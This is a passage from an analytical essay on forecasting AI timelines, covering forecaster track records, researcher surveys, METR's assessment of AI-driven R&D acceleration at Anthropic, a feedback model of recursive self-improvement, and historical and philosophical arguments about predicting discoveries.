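Another question concerned AI's time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates this from how often AI completes tasks of different lengths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time in April 2026 took people about an hour and a half. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters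 and the public for the end of the year were all three to four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a time horizon of three hours and six minutes.

Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

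Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, although many readers had considered it extreme. Events moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but it underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

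Todd gives two reasons for the errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. If a score doubles every four months, it goes from 2% to 64% in twenty months. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points every four months will predict only 12% for the same date.

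Most of these forecasts were about test scores and sales. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys show what a much larger group believes, but few of the dates they forecast have arrived. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the earlier surveys, whose results first appeared in 2014. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

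AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading conferences. It defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the year in which the combined probability reaches 50%:

| Survey | Date with even odds | Years away |
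|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, so even the newest figures are two years old. It had invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. Changes in the sample may also explain part of the shift between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts extended the survey from two publication venues to six and the number of participants rose about fourfold.

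The exact dates depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another and 90% by a third. Analysts must use judgement both to fit a smooth curve to each person's points and to combine the curves. The 2042 date comes from the combined curve, so there may be few researchers whose own forecasts are close to it.

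The wording of the question matters even more. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This gap makes little sense, since machines that could do every task could also do every job, and AI Impacts does not know why it is so large. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the gap was 69 years in 2023, and different ways of asking about the same definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years. AI Impacts asks very similar questions each time, so the trend towards earlier dates is more informative than any single date.

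The LEAP panel forecasts a later date for AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Combining the two expert medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. People who quote 2050 as the experts' median usually omit the 20% chance that it does not happen this century.

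### Famous mathematical problems

In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 with a million dollars for each solution. The researchers' median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

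Hardly anyone had expected this. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of an expert panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

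The researchers' date of 2054 for solving these mathematical problems is hard to reconcile with their date of 2042 for machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people. Such machines would be at least as good at mathematics as the best humans and would never tire, so it is odd to expect them to need another twelve years. A likely explanation is that many respondents judged each question separately and by human standards. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so the problems looked harder than ordinary jobs.

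Todd had a more specific reason for doubt: the problems in FrontierMath have known answers, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving those and having original insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small. AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by the month OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution. This weakens a common argument for late dates, that high test scores are weak evidence that AI can do original research.

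The result may not extend to fields such as drug development, where answers take much longer to check than proofs. Experts overestimated how hard mathematics would be for AI, but that does not mean everything else they consider hard will be easy. They might equally be underestimating the difficulty of things people do without effort, such as working with their hands.

### Forecasts that were right or too early

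Underestimating AI was not universal. Around the start of 2025, 421 people recorded forecasts for the end of that year in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
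| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, but too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They expected rapid progress and were about right on benchmarks, while the forecasts of the superforecasters and most experts on other panels were too low. But even this group expected only about half of the actual revenue.

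Company leaders have been even more optimistic. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. They know about systems they have not yet released, but they also have investors to attract. Todd found that the events in their short-range predictions took up to three times as long as they said. If the same were true of their longer forecasts, an event they expect in three years could take nine.

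### From test scores to superintelligence

It is tempting to correct expert forecasts of superintelligence by moving them earlier, since forecasters have mostly been too slow since 2021. The difficulty is knowing by how much. Suppose we take the LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050 for AGI, which is 24 years away, and assume that they are wrong by the same proportion as some earlier forecast:

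| Earlier forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 2122 |
| AI Digest forecasters, 2025: 40% on FrontierMath | 1 year | 1 year | 2050 |
| Todd, 2025: 97% on FrontierMath | About 5 years | About 1 year (for 94%) | About 2031 |
| AI researchers, 2024: a famous mathematical problem | About 29 years | Under 2 years | About 2028 |

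The corrected dates span almost a century. The recent errors deserve more weight than Simon's because they concern the kind of AI that exists today, so some shift towards earlier dates is reasonable. The size of that shift depends almost entirely on which past error one thinks is the best comparison. Nobody has scored a forecast of AGI or superintelligence.

There is also no agreed way to score a forecast of AGI. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a maximum score, and developers can aim for it directly. For AGI, forecasting organisations have had to rely on opinion. LEAP's question depends on whether most of its own panel agrees that AGI exists, and one question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether Nick Bostrom says so by 2030. Experts already disagree about whether AGI exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October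 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI already existed and 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, while 52.4% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but people who disagree on this cannot check their forecasts against the same record.

Being good at predicting benchmarks may not help people answer larger questions about AI. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. As Epoch AI explains, people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. For example, much of the disagreement between Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AI that can do everything. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation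 with people's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

The record is also short. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions in an AI forecasting tournament that began in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023. Many of the remaining questions in the 2022 tournament will not have answers until 2030. If company leaders' predicted dates for AGI are right, it will arrive before anyone can score those forecasts.

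## Forecasts based on AI doing AI research

Nobody has test scores from beyond human level, so there is no trend to extend there. Most forecasters who try to date the last step to superintelligence therefore start with how much AI speeds up AI research, which they can observe now, and then model what happens as AI gets better at helping with that research.

In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. I. J. Good predicted this in 1965, reasoning that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. The process can begin long before AI does all of the research. According to Genewein and colleagues, weak forms of it already exist in programs that search for better neural network designs and in AI that helps design chips.

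### The feedback model

The simplest model relates software efficiency to cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much AI work a developer gets out of a fixed number of chips, and cumulative research effort is all the work that has gone into improving the software. The parameter *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort would make the software four times as efficient.

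The feedback comes from assuming that AI does the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are now at work, so the time grows by only half that factor, which is 2^(1/*r* − 1).

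If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. The infinite series of doublings adds up to about 3.4 years, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Real efficiency can't be infinite, so some other constraint must slow the growth before then.

If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where every doubling takes the same amount of time.

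| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 years | 1,023 years |

All these figures assume that the first doubling takes a year and that *r* never changes. In practice *r* probably falls as researchers use up the easier improvements, so progress could speed up for a few years and then level off. Genewein and colleagues expect this S-shaped curve from any finite system, but nobody knows how high it would go.

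### What researchers know about *r*

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought, gave a central estimate of 1.2 for *r* and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for either an explosion or a slowdown.

Estimates of *r* are uncertain because the growth rates of research effort and algorithmic efficiency are both uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite rates at which algorithms become three times and six times as efficient each year. If cumulative research effort has been doubling every year, these rates give an *r* of about 1.6 and 2.6. If effort has been tripling each year, the threefold rate gives an *r* of exactly 1.

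Computing power makes the problem harder because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Over the past decade, AI companies hired people and bought chips at the same time, so forecasters cannot tell from the record how much each contributed. Their relative contributions matter because a software-only explosion would multiply the researchers and leave the number of chips almost unchanged.

The model can allow for this with one more number, *a*, between 0 and 1. If the number of AI researchers doubles but they have the same chips for experiments, useful research is multiplied by only 2^*a*. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. With *r* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, each doubling takes as long as the last, so growth is steady and there is no explosion.

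In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their analysis, labour could replace it easily. In the other, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models to be useful, labour could hardly replace it at all. They had too little data to tell which version was right.

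Better software would relieve some of the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, and better researchers would need fewer experiments. However, some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and the only way to find out is to train a large one.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how much AI speeds up research. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

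The main measurement is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, three of which were unreleased, rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

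Benchmarks also tend to test work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. METR acknowledged this problem and added that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

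METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though it called this very uncertain. Readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to make its progress look fast. METR took no payment, so its judgement deserves more weight than the company's own statements.

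Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Employees answered without much thought, and an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

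Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company said that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Even people with access to the internal data disagreed about how much AI was already speeding up research.

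### Time horizons and real research

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, around September 2028.

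It is not clear what a forecaster should conclude if AI reaches a one-year time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's August forecast, that nobody knows which time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, and they called this a huge weakness of their earlier method. Possibly no finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will take less time as AI improves, and the forecast dates depend heavily on the answer.

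The measurements are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

AI does worse when the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate next also takes judgement, and a poor choice may take months to show up in the results.

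A controlled experiment avoids relying on people's impressions of their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task. It compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI.

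The companies have published figures on their own research:

- In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, the company gave a figure of more than 45 times.
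- In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They had no human help with these. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The code figures are the least informative. If the amount of code grew more than fivefold in one quarter while the pace of progress roughly doubled over a year, most of the extra code did not lead to better AI.

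OpenAI's figures are more useful because they concern real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can complete at these companies are much shorter than METR's measurements suggest, and that the gap is growing. The best public models succeed half the time on METR's 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. If the length of real tasks AI can complete also doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would amount to a delay of about a year. Naam finds that this length has been growing much more slowly, at least at 80% success, which would make the delay far longer.

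Part of that slowness may arise because researchers probably give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, so its success rate can understate the improvement. Still, Naam is right that forecasts of automated research should give more weight to how AI does in actual research than to how it does on tasks designed for automatic marking.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's report on Anthropic led to one of the largest changes in a published AI forecast. In the November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues focused on the "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone, roughly the point at which an AI company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all six co-authors thought it would probably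 arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's settings for their model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
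|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain from each further point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

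The last method runs the model many times with different assumptions and discards the runs that don't fit the observation. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May moved the date later. February was about three months away at publication, so this part of the forecast will soon be easy to check.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from one company over about a year, and several use METR's estimate or the index it is based on. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

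The forecast has also moved a lot. The group's April 2025 scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027. By the end of that year, the group's model gave 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. These dates are for different milestones and are not directly comparable, but the forecasts clearly moved later and then earlier. Changing a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but these changes also show that one report from one company could shift the dates by more than a year, and another might shift them back.

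Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was also surprised. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi wrote that the move to earlier dates was mostly a correction that people should have made months before. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were now treating the earliest case as the expected one.

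### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part

Ege Erdil had seen the same news when he gave 2040 as his median for full automation. His forecast differs from Kokotajlo's partly because full automation, unlike replacing AI researchers, includes physical work. But he also gives a one-in-five chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, well below the AI Futures Project's figures, so part of the gap is a real disagreement.

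Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether a large supply of AI researchers can keep speeding up progress without a matching increase in chips and experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, research can accelerate as AI takes over more of it. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil argued that better algorithms have depended on growing computing power, so automating the researchers would soon lead to a shortage of chips. He also expected AI to need far more than research ability before it could take over the rest of the economy. In the feedback model, Kokotajlo expects *r* × *a* to stay above 1 for long enough to matter, and Erdil thinks it probably won't.

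METR's figures allow a crude estimate of *a*. Suppose that half of past progress came from more computation and half from better software. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast without adding computation, software alone must have improved 2.4 times as fast. What this implies depends on how much AI really multiplied the researchers' labour:

| Gain in labour from AI | Implied *a* | *r* must exceed |
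|---|---|---|
| 12-fold, as Anthropic's employees estimated | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 0.8 | 1.25 |

If the employees are right about how much AI helps them, a fast intelligence explosion is less likely, because an enormous gain in labour would have produced only a modest gain in progress. We would expect that if experiments were the main limit. If the gain in labour was smaller, each extra AI researcher helps more, and a value of *r* near Davidson and Houlden's central estimate would be almost enough for a fast explosion. Controlled experiments like METR's could give a better estimate of the labour gain if they also included people working without AI.

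METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. METR's finding is some evidence against an immediate shortage of chips, but Erdil's argument is about what happens after the number of AI researchers has grown a hundredfold.

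### Other routes beyond human level

Recursive self-improvement is only one way in which AI could get from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four, and expect developers to pursue them at the same time:

- **Scaling.** Developers use more computation, larger models and more data. If the cost of running a given system fell fourfold a year after AGI, the same budget could run 64 times as many copies after three years, or fewer copies that think faster. Nobody knows how much ability each further increase would buy.
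- **New paradigms.** A different design or training method could remove limits that scaling cannot. This is the hardest route to forecast because nobody can say what the discovery will be.
- **Groups of AIs.** Many AGIs could divide up work as the employees of a company do, but share information much faster. Copies of one model may gain less from working together than people with different skills do.
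- **Recursive improvement.** AI could improve the code and chips that later systems run on. It could also produce proofs, software and other data from which later systems learn, or free up resources by specialising. Growth could explode or fade within a few years, and there is no earlier case to fit a model to.

AGI might lead to superintelligence through many systems working together, even if no single system ever became much cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running many times faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. The main difficulties would then be paying for the computation and coordinating the work.

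They list seven frictions, each of which could slow one or more of these routes:

| Friction | What might reduce it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out, perhaps later this decade | Simulations and data that AI generates itself |
| Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks prove insufficient | Research into other designs, with help from AI |
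| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | AI that chooses better experiments |
| AI cannot form new concepts of its own | Learning by interacting with the world |
| Nobody can evaluate work beyond human ability | AI that helps people to judge AI |
| Companies or governments deliberately slow development | Commercial and military rivalry |

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows how an AI can overcome a lack of human data. It used search to find better moves than its network produced alone, trained the network on those moves, and repeated the process until it was far better than any person. But the rules of those games determine who won. Language models got worse when researchers repeatedly trained them on their own unchecked output.

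Evaluation is therefore probably the most serious obstacle to recursive improvement, because a system that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell improvements from mistakes. Mathematics and programming provide one, and AI has progressed fastest in those fields. Choosing a research direction or running a company has no such check, and AI was weakest in METR's experiments where judgement mattered. A superintelligence in the full sense has to be better than people at those tasks too.

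### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people should not expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than they are. Growth rarely keeps accelerating for long, he argues, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. This is fair, but superintelligence may need only a few years of acceleration. In the feedback model with *r* = 2, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in 3.3 years. METR's findings suggest that an acceleration has begun, although they can't show how long it will last.

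Thorstad also points out that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But over those four decades, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, so *r* was around 5. Chips did not design their successors, and the number of human researchers grew slowly, so progress didn't explode. Because *r* can stay well above 1 even when ideas become much harder to find, Thorstad's evidence does not rule out an explosion. The history of chips also doesn't establish *r* for AI software.

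Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If AI speeds up nine tenths of research without limit and cannot speed up the last tenth, research as a whole will never go more than ten times as fast. A company that has to wait for large training runs or a new chip factory has this problem. But research going ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which might be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence.

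Thorstad's remaining objections are that chips and energy face physical limits, and that steady improvements in chess and weather forecasting have taken exponentially more computation. Physical limits will end the growth in computing at some point, but the brain runs on about 20 watts, so present hardware is probably far from them. And even if every doubling of efficiency brings the same improvement, faster doublings still bring faster improvement. With *r* = 2, the fifth doubling takes only three months, so the gains arrive four times as fast as they did in the first. With *r* below 1, however, each doubling takes longer than the last and brings no more improvement, so progress becomes very slow.

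Thorstad argues convincingly against an intelligence explosion that continues indefinitely. His case against a burst lasting a few years depends on the values of *r* and *a*, which nobody has measured well.

Scott Alexander's forecast for the time between AGI and superintelligence is about as wide as this uncertainty suggests. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than two years, 50% that it takes less than ten and 75% that it takes less than fifty. If AGI arrived in 2030, there would be a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2032 and a 25% chance that it still didn't exist in 2080.

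## What the cases share and where they differ

Forecasts of superintelligence differ by decades, even among people who study the same data. Forecasters of flight, the atomic bomb and fusion power were also guessing until somebody found a way to calculate or measure how hard the task was.

| Technology | What showed it was possible | First useful calculation or measurement of the difficulty | Main obstacle | Forecasters' usual error |
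|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight (1903) | Birds | 1901, the Wrights' wind tunnel | Wrong data on lift, and steering | Too pessimistic |
| Atomic bomb (1945) | The heat of radium | 1939–40, estimates of critical mass | An undiscovered reaction, then separating isotopes | Too pessimistic |
| Fusion power (not yet) | The Sun | 1955, the Lawson criterion | Keeping the fuel hot for long enough in an affordable machine | Too optimistic |
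| Superintelligence (not yet) | The brain, but only for human-level intelligence | None yet; Cotra's 2020 report is a rough substitute | Unknown | Too optimistic in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly too pessimistic since 2021 |

In each case, the existence proof came long before anyone could estimate the difficulty. Physicists discovered radium's heat 36 years before Perrin estimated a critical mass.

A good calculation did not always mean success was near. The Wrights flew two years after their wind tunnel tests, and the first atomic bomb exploded five years after Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum, but fusion researchers have had the Lawson criterion for 71 years. Unlike the Wrights or Frisch and Peierls, Lawson had worked out what a reactor must achieve but not what to build.

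If more computation reliably makes AI more capable, an estimate of the computation that superintelligence needs is close to a schedule for building it. If a new idea is also necessary, the estimate is a target that nobody knows how to reach, as the Lawson criterion for fusion was in 1955.

AI developers can test many ideas on small models within days, and even their largest training runs take months rather than decades. In this respect they are closer to the Wrights than to fusion researchers. Unlike either group, however, AI developers do not know what to measure.

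Forecasters could not have told from anything in the table whether to be optimistic or sceptical. Sceptics about flight and atomic energy judged the methods they knew and missed the ones that worked. Optimists about fusion knew how much energy the fuel held but underestimated how hard the machine would be to build. Someone forecasting AI today could be making either mistake.

### Predicting discoveries

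Some philosophers think nobody can forecast discoveries, even in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. Because the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, he concluded that no scientific method can predict that course either.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and the axle. The forecaster has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years. MacIntyre thought the same problem applied to predicting any invention that depends on a radically new concept.

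Applied to superintelligence, the argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence requires at least one idea that nobody has had yet.
2. Anyone who could say exactly what the idea is would already have it.
3. So nobody can predict the content of the idea.
4. Without knowing the content of an idea, nobody can say how long it will take to find.
5. So nobody can forecast when superintelligence will arrive.

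Step 1 is disputed, since some researchers expect existing methods to be enough. Step 2 is nearly true by definition, but it rules out less than it seems to, because people can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted an easier way to move heavy loads without describing a wheel. Szilard knew what kind of reaction he needed five years before anyone found an element that would sustain it. The same kind of prediction is possible for superintelligence, because its definition concerns only what it does.

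Step 4 is the weakest, because forecasters can sometimes predict a rate of progress without knowing the discoveries behind it, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, through inventions that nobody could have described when the trend began. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says this trend, Moore's Law, was partly self-fulfilling, because chip companies used it as a shared schedule. War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* describes how the performance of weapons grew regularly for 700 years, through many inventions.

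Researchers can also test which trends make good forecasts. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from old data and comparing it with what happened next. Forecasts based on how much of a product companies had made were more accurate than forecasts based on how much time had passed. If AI is similar, a trend measured in years will stop holding when spending speeds up or slows down.

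Popper distinguished trends from laws of nature and warned that a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade if the conditions behind it change. So a forecaster who extends a trend should also say what keeps it going. Growth in computing power, for example, depends on investors who expect to make money from it.

Averages are also less helpful if success depends on a single idea unlike any before it. The physicist David Deutsch thinks AGI depends on such an idea. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that AGI must be possible because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thought that nobody understood how minds create new explanations, and that faster computers could not make up for this.

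Deutsch thought it plausible that AGI was missing only a single idea, although it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. Such an idea could come next month or next century, so his view is not a reason to expect AGI late. AI's progress since 2012 counts against part of his view, because AI now proves open theorems even though nobody has explained creativity. An AI that formed an important scientific concept of its own would be much stronger evidence against him.

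*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes a talk by two forecasters from GeoVane, who also came to agree more with Popper. They predicted that people will prove unable to make accurate, repeatable long-term predictions.

Forecasters can't use even a reliable trend to predict a date unless they know how far it has to go. Lanier made this point about unknown terrain in his essay for Edge, in response to people who expected to understand the brain soon because knowledge of it was growing exponentially. He called this kind of thinking "premature mystery reduction".

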